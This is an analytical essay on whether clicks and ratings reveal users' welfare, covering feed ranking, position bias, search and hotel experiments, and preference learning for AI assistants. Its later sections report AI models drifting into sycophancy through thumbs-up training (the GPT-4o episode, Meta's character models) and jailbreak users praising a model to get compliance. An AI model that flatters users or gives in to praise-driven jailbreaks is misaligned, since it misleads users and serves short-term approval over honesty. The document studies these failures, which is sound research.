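In an extension of the model, the user chooses her next item from several previews. She scans them in random order and takes the first that appeals to system 1. If none does, system 2 picks the best one or decides to leave. This closely resembles satisficing, except that her standard is based on her impulses rather than her welfare. If she skipped a good post and opened a tempting one further down, an analyst who mistook her for an ordinary satisficer would conclude that the tempting post was better for her.

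More previews give system 2 a better selection but make it less likely to determine the choice. If each preview has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two previews and 89% with ten. The number of previews that maximizes engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. There are exceptions, because a user who expects to get drawn in may become pickier about staying.

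Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, drop the two systems and give every item two values. Enrichment is what the user really wants to get out of an item. Temptation is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest choice score, which is

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When she rates an item afterwards, the same formula applies with a higher λ, because Anwar and colleagues assume that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. She also always has an outside option, such as going to bed.

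Take the woman who saw a clip of quarrelling celebrities and a report on plans to close her daughter's school. With invented values, and with λ at 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating, her scores are:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School report | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Celebrity clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Going to bed | 5 | 2 | 2.75 | 4.25 |

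If the app offers only the report, she reads it and gets 8. If the app adds the clip, she watches that and gets 2, although the report is still available. Adding an item can therefore make her much worse off. For a satisficer with a fixed standard, the harm depends on where the app puts the item. A good-enough post above c may keep her from reaching c, but a post added at the bottom of the list can't hurt her.

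Recommending only the most enriching items can fail because people may not choose them. One of the paper's authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, then saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment for the user in each round, including any enrichment from what she does instead if she turns the item down. For a student who should be revising, that may mean recommending something worthwhile but slightly dull, so that she turns it down and goes back to revising.

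Their recommender did better than the alternatives in simulations with 1,000 users and in a test based on film ratings from the MovieLens website. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, and the researchers had to simulate choices in the film test too, because the data did not record which films had been recommended to people. The tests did not examine whether real people behave as the model assumes, so they show only that the method works if people do.

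The model also assumes that the user compares every post on offer. Suppose a satisficer opens post a without reaching post c, and rates c higher when she reads it another day. The estimation method has no term for unread posts, so it would tend to account for her choice by assigning a high temptation value to post a. The company might then hide post a to protect her from it, when changing the order of the posts would have been enough.

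### Telling them apart

A company could change the conditions of choice and see what happens. These are the predictions for a user who thinks c is better for her than a, most of them deduced from the models and not yet tested:

| Change | Satisficing | Impulsive first pick (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Weighing temptation (Anwar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order is shuffled | Opens the first post that is good enough | Opens the first post that appeals on impulse | Opens the same post in any order |
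| Search is easier | Finds better posts, especially if her standard rises | Meets tempting posts sooner and may stay longer | No change if she already compared everything |
| She can commit in advance | Has little use for a time limit but would like a better order | Sets limits, if she foresees the problem | Removes tempting posts, if she foresees the problem |
| She is asked later | Prefers c but accepts how she chose | Wishes she had stopped sooner | Prefers c and wishes she had resisted a |

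Shuffling is the easiest of these changes, but it only separates the last account from the other two. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that a post's position strongly affected how often people liked or reposted it. That result is consistent with any of three explanations: people satisfice, act on impulse, or read only the top of the feed.

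Asking her later which post she prefers doesn't help much either, because both a satisficer and a tempted user may answer c. A better question is whether she knew about c when she opened a.

Choosing a commitment is more informative. A satisficer who wants to spend less time on an app can leave, so she has little reason to pay to be locked out of it. But choosing a restriction is evidence of temptation only if an untempted person wouldn't want it. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 people spent a week with each of three versions of YouTube. One put recommendations first, another put search first, and the third let them switch between the two. Someone who picks the search version in advance may be avoiding temptation, or she may just find the video she wants faster that way.

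Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tests that use only behavioral data. A company could insert breaks into the feed and see whether people leave straight afterwards. If they do, system 1 was probably keeping them there. The company could also check whether visits get longer while fewer people visit at all, as one would expect when content becomes more moreish. However, they note that interpreting the results also depends on the designer's beliefs about what a break does to people.

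### What people wanted from Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through their tweets, about 20 each, in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

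Participants rated tweets from the engagement-based feed 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those from the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Tweets from the engagement-based feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed, yet participants rated its tweets almost no higher overall.

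The researchers also worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same 20 or so tweets by that person's answers. These feeds contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With only 20 or so tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

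The audit can't distinguish temptation from satisficing. The researchers had people judge every tweet in random order, which removed the effects of search and position from the ratings. But they didn't record what the same people would have done with these tweets in ordinary use, so we can't tell why people engage with them. The result for political tweets fits satisficing somewhat poorly. If people engaged only with posts they found good enough, a ranking model should learn to find more such posts. This is weak evidence, though, because a tweet can get a lower rating without falling below anyone's standard.

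Engagement isn't strong evidence of temptation either, because people may engage with a post to object to it. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found X's feed favors posts that conflict with users' own values. The researchers suggest this may happen because users reply to posts they dislike. Someone who writes an angry reply hasn't settled for the post and may not have found it tempting, but the ranking model still treats her reply as engagement.

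*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the news feeds young adults put together for themselves had less in common with an engagement-maximizing feed than randomly generated feeds did. If people merely settled for decent stories, engagement would be a poor guide to what they wanted, but it should still do better than chance. Something else must have contributed. It could be temptation, or it could be that people choose more respectable news when they know researchers will look at it.

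### Experiments that re-ranked feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension altered the feeds of people who used these services on a computer, and 9,386 people kept it installed for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group.

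Political polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, a change that Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges is small. The in-feed surveys found no effects. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the new rankings a relief. He also quotes the study's lead author, Jonathan Stray: "No, we don't know why we see this particular pattern."

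This experiment can't separate temptation from satisficing. The rankings added and removed posts as well as reordering them, and even reordering alone would affect both satisficers and impulsive users.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports an experiment with 1,256 people on X before the 2024 election. For one week, the researchers moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down in people's feeds. They measured participants' emotions and their feelings towards the other party. These measures don't show whether participants would endorse the feed, because a person can feel calmer with a feed and still not want it.

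*Compass* (2026) comes closer to the question because it asks people to reflect on posts while they scroll. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even significant differences would not have distinguished temptation from satisficing, because pausing to think could help a tempted user resist a post or prompt a satisficer to raise her standard.

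### Paying to use the phone less

The best evidence of temptation comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). They say that people have a self-control problem if they consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and used a phone app to record how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

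The researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit. Using the tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted them and kept using them to the end of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others, or 16% less. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

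A separate random group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less, or 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This persistence suggests that use is partly a habit. Using a model that included both habit and self-control, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

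Unlike the feed experiments, this experiment can distinguish temptation from satisficing, at least for total time. Satisficing doesn't explain why people would pay for a lock on their own phones. Forgetfulness might partly explain it, since a locked app also reminds people of their plans. Participants set limits with guidance from the surveys, to match the screen time they said they wanted, and the researchers expect the tool would have had less effect without this help.

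In the experiment, temptation appears to have affected some people's phone use much more than others'. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same data, estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks. They stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. The experiment doesn't show what people opened. Someone with no self-control problem would still spend time on these apps, and could spend all of it on posts that were merely good enough.

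The data are from 2020, before short videos came to dominate many feeds. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) presents newer research by the economist Renjie Bao, who studied an American platform for dramas in one-minute episodes. Bao inferred how much people planned to watch from how much credit they bought, and estimates that paying users watched 82.1% more than they intended. In his model, a temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, so each new episode arrives while the viewer is still tempted. He estimates that longer episodes, default limits and breaks would leave viewers better off in the long run.

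Satisficing is an unlikely explanation here, because a viewer who wants to know what happens next has only one episode to choose. But this wasn't an experiment, and some viewers may have watched more than they planned because the drama turned out better than they expected.

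## What AI models learn when trained on satisficing choices

Suppose an app shows the user from the four-post example only posts a and c in 100 sessions. Both are good enough for her. The app lists a first in 80 sessions and c first in 20. She opens whichever post comes first and then leaves, so the log contains 80 clicks on a and 20 on c, even though c is better for her.

A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry formula to this log treats each session as a pick between the two posts. The best fit gives a an 80% chance of winning, which means

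score of a − score of c = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39

The score accurately predicts her behavior. If the app keeps listing a first four times out of five, she will keep opening it four times out of five. But the score doesn't indicate which post is better for her, because the whole gap between a and c comes from the display order. A model that predicts each post's clicks separately would also rank a above c, with click rates of 80% and 20%, unless it accounted for position.

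If the app then sorts posts by score, it lists post a first in every session, and a gets all of the next 100 clicks. Refitting on all 200 sessions raises the gap between a and c to ln(180/20), or 2.20, and after 300 sessions it is 2.64. If the developer refits on only the newest sessions, the gap grows without limit, because post c has no clicks in them. The user previously got c in one session out of five and now never gets it. With the values from the previous section, 6 for a and 8 for c, her average falls from 6.4 to 6.

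The company can't see this loss in its click figures. She opens one post per session whatever the order, so an A/B test that counts clicks would show no difference between the best order and the worst. A test that measures time spent might show one, if she spends longer on better posts.

Randomizing the order stops the loop. If each post comes first in half of the sessions, each gets half of the clicks, and the estimated gap is ln(50/50), which is zero. The developer no longer concludes that a is better, but the estimated tie is also wrong. The estimate would still be zero if a were much better than c.

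Randomizing the order helps more if her standard varies, as in the earlier example where c is good enough 80% of the time and a 60%. In the original 100 sessions, she would open a 48 times and c 32 times, so the fit would still rank a above c. With a random order, she would open c 50 times and a 30 times, and the fit would correctly rank c higher.

### The cascade model

Search engines have the same problem, because people click high-ranked results partly for their position. *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested four explanations of this effect by altering the rankings of a major search engine. The experiment swapped neighboring results and produced more than 100,000 observations, according to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013). A "cascade" model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile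 result, best explained clicks on the top few results. From the fourth result down, it predicted clicks worse than a model with no position effect.

*Cascading Bandits* (2015) states the model exactly. The user looks at the first result, which attracts her with some probability w₁. If it does, she clicks it and looks at nothing else. If not, she moves to the second, which attracts her with probability w₂, and so on. The chance that she clicks result k is therefore

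(1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × … × (1 − wₖ₋₁) × wₖ

This is satisficing with a fixed reading order, where w is the chance that a post is good enough. To estimate w for a post, we divide its clicks by the number of times a user reached it. In the example, the user opened post a all 80 times she reached it and post c all 20 times she reached it, so both have a w of 1. Even a model that describes her behavior perfectly gives the two posts the same score, because w measures how often a post is good enough, not how good it is.

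Demsyn-Jones (2022) writes in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* that the literal cascade model is easy to refute with data from Thumbtack, a website where people hire plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. Some visitors leave before seeing the whole list, without contacting anyone. Others contact several professionals, or scroll back up and contact someone they had passed. Among customers who contact exactly two people from a list, about 30% contact the lower-ranked one first.

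Some of this fits looser forms of satisficing, since a customer may want two acceptable quotes. But people who go back up the list have probably compared some of their options. Hiring a plumber matters more than opening a link, so we should expect people to compare more here than on a feed.

### Correcting for position

Thumbtack corrects for position with a simpler model, which multiplies two probabilities:

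P(contact) = P(the customer looks at that position) × P(the professional is relevant)

The company can't estimate the first factor from ordinary data. It tries to put the best professionals at the top, so high positions would get more contacts even if everyone read the whole list. The company therefore ran an experiment on half of its traffic, picking one of 11 position swaps at random for each search. Ten of the swaps exchanged adjacent positions, from 1 and 2 down to 10 and 11, and the last exchanged positions 11 and 19.

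To compare positions 1 and 2, the company measures the contact rate in each position for professionals it would normally put in position 1 and for those it would normally put in position 2, then averages the two rates for each position. Both averages cover the same two groups, so the difference between them comes from position.

Customers' attention fell steeply over the first few positions, but less steeply than the company had estimated from data without randomization. The company had mistaken some of the effect of quality for an effect of position, so it had been giving professionals low on the list too much credit for each contact. A crude correction for position can therefore overshoot. The experiment did little harm, since the share of visitors who contacted anyone was only 0.47% lower in the experimental half, which could be chance.

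Thumbtack first used the results to divide each professional's contacts by the number expected for the positions where that professional had appeared. It later also used the results for inverse propensity weighting, which gives a contact more weight in training when it comes from a position few customers look at. If customers look at position 15 a tenth as often as position 1, a contact from position 15 counts ten times as much.

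In A/B tests, the first change raised the share of visitors who contacted someone by 1.6%, and the second raised it by another 0.7%, though that gain was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Both new versions also included other improvements, so the corrections may not account for all of the gains. The tests measured how many people found someone suitable, but not whether someone better was further down the list.

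Both corrections assume that whether people look at a post depends only on its position. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of such methods, lists this among their standard assumptions. The assumption is false for a satisficer, who looks at the second post only if the first wasn't good enough.

Suppose that, across the whole app, half of users go on to the second post, so the developer assumes that this is true for a and c as well. In fact, the user never goes on after either. The two corrections then give:

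| | Post a | Post c |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 80 | 20 |
| Expected clicks | 80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90 | 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60 |
| Clicks divided by expected clicks | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Clicks after inverse propensity weighting | 80 | 20 |

The first correction narrows the gap but leaves *a* ahead. The second changes nothing, because every click was on the first post and so has a weight of 1. The first correction would produce a tie if the developer knew that nobody reads past these two posts. The cascade model allows for this, but *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* notes that such click models need many clicks on each item, which is a problem for services where most items get few.

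### Hotels in random order

The travel website Expedia ran a larger experiment in 2012 and 2013, showing hotels in random order in about 30% of searches. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) analyzes 51,510 of these searches, with an average of 26 hotels each. People opened an average of 1.14 hotel pages. Since everyone in the data opened at least one, at least 85% opened exactly one.

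Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, when the average was 4.39%. It raised the chance of a booking by 0.104 points, when the average was 0.27%. Both increases are about 40% of the average, so position affects what people book as well as what they click.

Ursu (2016) used the same experiment in *The Power of Rankings* and found that, under the random order, position affected which hotels people opened but not whether they booked a hotel once they had opened it. Under Expedia's normal ranking, position seemed to affect booking after opening too, because the better hotels were at the top. So a booking is decent evidence that the hotel was acceptable on inspection, but poor evidence that it was better than the 25 others, because most people inspected only one.

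This doesn't prove that people satisfice. Greminger and Ursu both model them as optimal searchers, who stop when another look isn't worth the effort, and the data don't show how far people scrolled or in what order they clicked. Greminger also finds that moving up the list helps a hotel more if people tend to choose it more often at any position. The cascade model predicts the same thing, because a hotel that satisfies more people benefits more when more people reach it.

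The hotel studies also provide the best case for learning from choices. Ursu uses the randomized searches to infer hotels' value to customers, and estimates that sorting hotels by that value would benefit customers by an average of $28.69 each. At least 40% of that benefit would come from easier search. Greminger finds that a ranking designed to increase bookings would also leave customers better off, although earlier work on the same data found sharper conflicts between revenue and customers' welfare.

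Satisficing weakens these conclusions but doesn't overturn them. A hotel that people often book when they see it is probably acceptable to many of them, and putting such hotels first saves people effort. But both studies infer a hotel's value from how often people choose it. If two hotels satisfy nearly everyone, their booking rates will be similar even if one is much better. The dollar figures also depend on the assumption that people search optimally.

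### Reading the order of clicks

Many people click more than once, and some methods treat the order of their clicks as further evidence. In *IncVNM*, Wei and Liu (2026) propose a recommender for products with uncertain outcomes, such as investments. They assume that a user first clicks the product that interests her most, then returns to the list and clicks the next most interesting one. So they rank each product she clicks above the next, and the last one above everything she didn't open.

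Suppose the user with four posts has time for two. If the list is alphabetical, she opens a, then comes back and opens c. The method infers that a is better than c, and that c is better than b and d. If the list is reversed, she opens c and then a, so the method infers that c is better than a. The app's layout has reversed the inferred order of the two best posts, even though her welfare preference hasn't changed.

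Wei and Liu attribute errors in clicks to accidents and to products that are hard to tell apart. Their method can therefore override a comparison, with a penalty for doing so, and it did better than four alternatives in experiments with different error rates. This helps most when errors go in both directions. If the app always shows options in the same order, a satisficer's errors all favor whatever comes first, so more data only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

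This assumption is more plausible when the user reads all of a short list before clicking, or when she tends to click items shown later over those shown earlier.

### A menu of one

Someone who asks an AI assistant a question usually gets one answer and has no other to compare it with. She can accept it or do something else, such as ask again or give up. If she accepts it, it met her standard, but she may still have preferred another answer that the assistant could have written.

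Suppose a user accepts any answer worth at least 6 out of 10. An answer worth 6 and an answer worth 10 then leave the same record. A model that learns from many users can still detect which answers are better, because users' standards differ and a better answer will satisfy more of them. But once nearly everyone accepts an answer, further improvements barely change the acceptance rate. Something else that raises the rate slightly, such as a compliment, can then influence training more than a real improvement does. Satisficing could make flattery a bigger problem in this way, although none of the studies below tested this directly.

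Other actions reveal more. If she presses the button for a new answer and accepts the second one, the first probably fell short and the second did not, so the second is probably better. We can draw the same kind of inference when she skips a and opens c. However, she may have liked the first answer and been curious what else the assistant would write.

If she rephrases her question, that also suggests the first answer fell short. But the second answer responds to a different question, so if it is better, that may be because she explained herself better. Her new wording may still show what the first answer lacked.

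Leaving is the hardest action to interpret, because the user may have found what she needed or given up. Staying is ambiguous too, because a person who keeps chatting to a fictional character is probably enjoying it, but a person who sends a fourth message about a broken spreadsheet probably isn't.

### Complaints and praise in chat logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such signals in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free service where people used GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS comes from a website where people test and compare models. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every message after the first. In the later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, including rephrased requests, corrections and demands for missing information, and praise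 was rare.

A satisficing user can leave once an answer is good enough, and has a reason to write again only if it falls short. Chat logs therefore contain much better evidence about failures than about degrees of success, and developers shouldn't count every continued conversation as a sign that the user is satisfied.

Complaints can reveal what a user's standard was. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare answers in the LMSYS data that drew complaints with the assistant's next answers. The model scored the later answer higher 58% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it didn't. Users evidently left much of what they wanted out of their original questions.

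Praise was less reliable. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS data, many came from users trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to do something it is supposed to refuse. These users praised the model to encourage it, which neither satisficing nor a taste for flattery explains. A model trained to produce whatever earns praise would learn to give in to them.

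An earlier method trained models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had complained about. Liu and colleagues found that this method could make a model worse. They instead had a stronger model use the content of the complaints to write improved answers. Training on these answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### Thumbs-up and flattery

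The withdrawn GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, shows how much weight such signals can get. OpenAI says the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted users' favorable reactions over these doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

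OpenAI also says that thumbs ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That fits the menu-of-one argument, because users give a thumbs-down when an answer falls below their standard. A thumbs-up can't show that a franker answer would have been better, because the user never saw one.

But satisficing doesn't explain why the model became more flattering. If users approved of every answer that was good enough, a frank answer and a flattering one that both met that standard would earn the same reward, and training wouldn't favor either. Flattery must have earned extra approval in some cases, perhaps by making weak answers seem good enough. OpenAI believes that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Its tests also included side-by-side comparisons, in which users see an alternative, but its account doesn't report those results separately.

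Researchers at Meta found another route to flattery. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained smaller models to predict how users would react to an answer, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions agreed fairly well with the main reward model, which Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons of answers. But the researchers concluded that they were unsuitable as direct training targets, for four reasons:

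- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups favored long answers over useful questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters were saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night". The model learned to reward such pleasantries.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could predict reactions by recognizing the activity, without judging the answer.
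- The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Satisficing can explain the first two problems. If a thumbs-up means "this will do", people will give it when they stop looking, and the model will reward whatever tends to appear at that moment. Nie and colleagues connect the second problem to the flattery in ChatGPT. A model can learn to flatter users even if they don't enjoy the pleasantries and only gave a thumbs-up to mark the end of a successful conversation.

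The third problem may arise because people have different standards for different activities, or because the model is better at some activities than others. The fourth is a more general failure to separate the quality of one answer from the mood of the conversation. All four problems can arise even if users don't like flattery, though users of a romantic character may well like it.

Meta's twelfth version failed for a different reason. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. On internal conversations, the new answers scored higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. This can happen whether or not the people whose choices make up the data satisfice.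 Meta now tries to keep the share of comparisons in which a new version scores higher below 65%, and uses the predicted reactions only to help select training examples.

Annotators who compare two answers see both options, but their picks were also noisy. In one test, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model without this training predicted a randomly chosen annotator's pick 59% of the time, and training raised this to 60% at best. For pairs on which all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. Annotators could disagree because they satisfice, each taking the first good-enough answer they read, or because their tastes differ. If all three saw the same answer first, satisficing could also make them agree, so their agreement may not show that they prefer that answer.

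### Approval before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that users approve of answers that may harm them. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated system to flag conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that might lead users to believe something false, adopt Claude's moral judgments, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. For example, some users asked for complete messages to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged. Of 1.5 million sampled conversations, fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks.

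The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments in ways that conflicted with their own values. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so this group was partly selected for dissatisfaction. When users had apparently come to believe something false, the share stayed above average, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the error.

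Satisficing explains how a user can approve of a ready-made message without knowing that she would have preferred help writing her own, but not why risky conversations get more approval than others. Short-term appeal explains this better, because it is pleasant to hear that you are right and convenient to get a message you can send at once. Alternatively, people who ask for a verdict or a script may be easier to satisfy. The data can't show which explanation is right, because users rated whole conversations and saw no alternative answers.

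A reward model does not necessarily reproduce the pattern in these ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite risky answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among them. The model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, chose risky answers about as often as they occurred in the sample. It did not strongly encourage them, although the thumbs ratings might suggest it would, and it did not reliably discourage them either.

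### Engagement as a goal

AI companies differ in how openly they treat engagement as a goal. Nie and colleagues state that their goal is to increase it, and they measure how regularly people use Meta's AI characters and how much they use them when they do. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on the second measure. The researchers present this as progress in making social chat models, and they also tracked safety and refusals. But their tests don't show whether people were glad of the extra conversations.

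After withdrawing its update, however, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues also warn that training on users' immediate approval may conflict with their long-term interests.

Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide when people later regret what they approved. It helps less with satisficing, because a user can be content for years with an assistant whose answers are good enough and never find out how much better the answers could have been.

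## Recording and varying the conditions of choice

A company can learn more from choices if it records how people made them or varies the conditions in which they make them. If a user reads a, scrolls past it and then clicks on c, her click shows that c is better than a, provided that she satisfices and her standard didn't drop in between. The click alone, without the record that she had read a and passed it over, doesn't show this.

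Studies that record and vary the conditions of choice can help establish three of the four premises for treating a click as evidence of welfare: that the user considered the other option, that she chose the one she ranked highest, and that the presentation didn't determine her choice. They can't establish the fourth, that she would endorse the ranking she acted on, because they still use only her choices as evidence.

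### Posts she passed over

The inference from a skipped post applies to limited searchers as well as satisficers, since a limited searcher who reads both a and c and opens c also thinks c is better. The inference requires evidence that she looked at a, so a record of what she looked at supports the premise that she considered it.

Researchers who study search engines call this rule "Click > Skip Above". If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results on a page, the rule implies that the third is better than the second, and that the fifth is better than both the second and the fourth. It doesn't compare the clicked results with each other or with results below them.

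*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested the rule by tracking the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The researchers got usable recordings from 29 students in one phase and 16 in another. Separate judges saw the results in random order and ranked them by how promising they looked. When a judge preferred one result to another, the rule gave the same preference 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule did about as well when the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results (79.6%) or reversed the whole page (83.0%).

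The eye movements also show that the rule can go wrong, because students never saw some of the results they appeared to skip. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. Before clicking the fifth, they had looked at the first only 55% of the time. Some of the results recorded as unseen, however, were glances the eye tracker missed.

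Joachims and colleagues also tried a rule based on click order. Their rule assumed that later clicks are better because people know more by then, whereas Wei and Liu's recommender assumes that people click the best item first. The rule agreed with the judges 67% of the time in the first phase but only 29% of the time when the page was reversed. There were few such cases, but they suggest that click order is a poor guide in either direction.

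These students were looking for things like a chef's homepage, so other people could judge which result was best, but a feed has no such judges. Feed users also click on a headline before they have read the article. In the student study, the rule agreed slightly less often with judges who had rated the full pages (78%) than with those who had rated the short descriptions (83%).

Many apps also don't know what their users looked at. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app. For 11,440 clicks, the app had stored a list of articles it recommended to that user that day. Only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on the list, compared with 9.13% expected from the pool of articles recommended that day. Nearly two-thirds of all clicks came through the app's headline sections. The logs recorded which articles were on each list, but not whether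 they appeared on the screen or whether the app made the list before the click.

If a developer treated every unclicked article on those lists as skipped, many of the comparisons would involve articles the user never saw. Other apps may keep better records. An app could log how long each post stays on the screen. This takes no effort from the user, but it doesn't prove that she read the post. It also takes away some of her privacy, and the company could use a detailed record of what holds her attention to keep her scrolling.

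### Shuffled lists

Every comparison from the skip rule ranks a post above one that appeared higher in the list. If the order never changes, a model trained only on these comparisons could fit them all by reversing the list. Shuffling prevents this because each pair of posts then appears in both orders. It also helps with the premise about presentation, since no post benefits from always being on top.

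Take again the user who sees only posts a and c in 100 sessions. Suppose first that her standard varies, so that c is good enough in 80% of sessions and a in 60%, and that she leaves if neither is. Then suppose instead that both are always good enough:

| Her standard | Order | Opens a | Opens c | Passes a, opens c | Passes c, opens a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | a first in 80 sessions | 48 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
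| Varies | Random | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed | a first in 80 sessions | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | Random | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If her standard varies, the record of skipped posts favors c even when the app usually lists a first and a gets the most clicks. There would be no skips to learn from if the app had always listed c first, but shuffling the order ensures that there are some.

If her standard is fixed, the skip record contains no comparisons. This is more informative than the tie in the click totals, because it shows the developer that the data contain no evidence about whether a or c is better. Benkert and Netzer's theorem implies that further shuffling will not change this.

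Shuffling makes good posts harder to find and can mislead people who treat the order as advice. In the normal and swapped versions of the Google experiment, judges thought the second result was better than the first in 56 cases. Students clicked only the first in 15 of these and only the second in 9, although people generally looked at the top two about equally often. Joachims and colleagues attributed this to trust in Google. Satisficing could explain part of it, since for about 43% of clicks on the first result, students had not yet looked at the second.

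Users who trust the order take a high position as a sign that the company expects them to like the post. Shuffling posts without telling these users misleads them, but telling them may change how they search. Swapping only neighboring items, as Thumbtack did, limits the harm but gives less information about items far apart in the order.

### Making the comparison easier

Shuffling the options can't make a user read c if a is already good enough. Showing her both side by side might, especially if they are short. In the experiment with sums, students almost always chose the best prize when the amounts were written in figures instead of words. This suggests that people who satisfice when comparing options takes effort may stop satisficing when it is easy.

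This design can distinguish between two good-enough options, because a user who has read both can pick the better one even if she would have accepted either. It makes the premise about consideration hold, and probably the one about taking the highest-ranked option. But both premises depend on her reading the two options, and putting two long AI answers on one screen doesn't ensure that.

Shorter answers or summaries would make a rater more likely to read both options. But if she sees only summaries, we learn which summary she prefers, and the full answer might contain an error that its summary leaves out.

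In *Which Way To Nudge?*, Goldin (2015) calls a presentation a "revelatory frame" if people's choices under it reflect their true preferences. Goldin's main example is a sandwich shop where customers tend to take apples or oranges depending on which basket is more prominent. The shop could create a revelatory frame by removing both baskets and asking each customer which fruit she wants. In other settings, people might choose well if they have more time, better information or a warning about likely mistakes.

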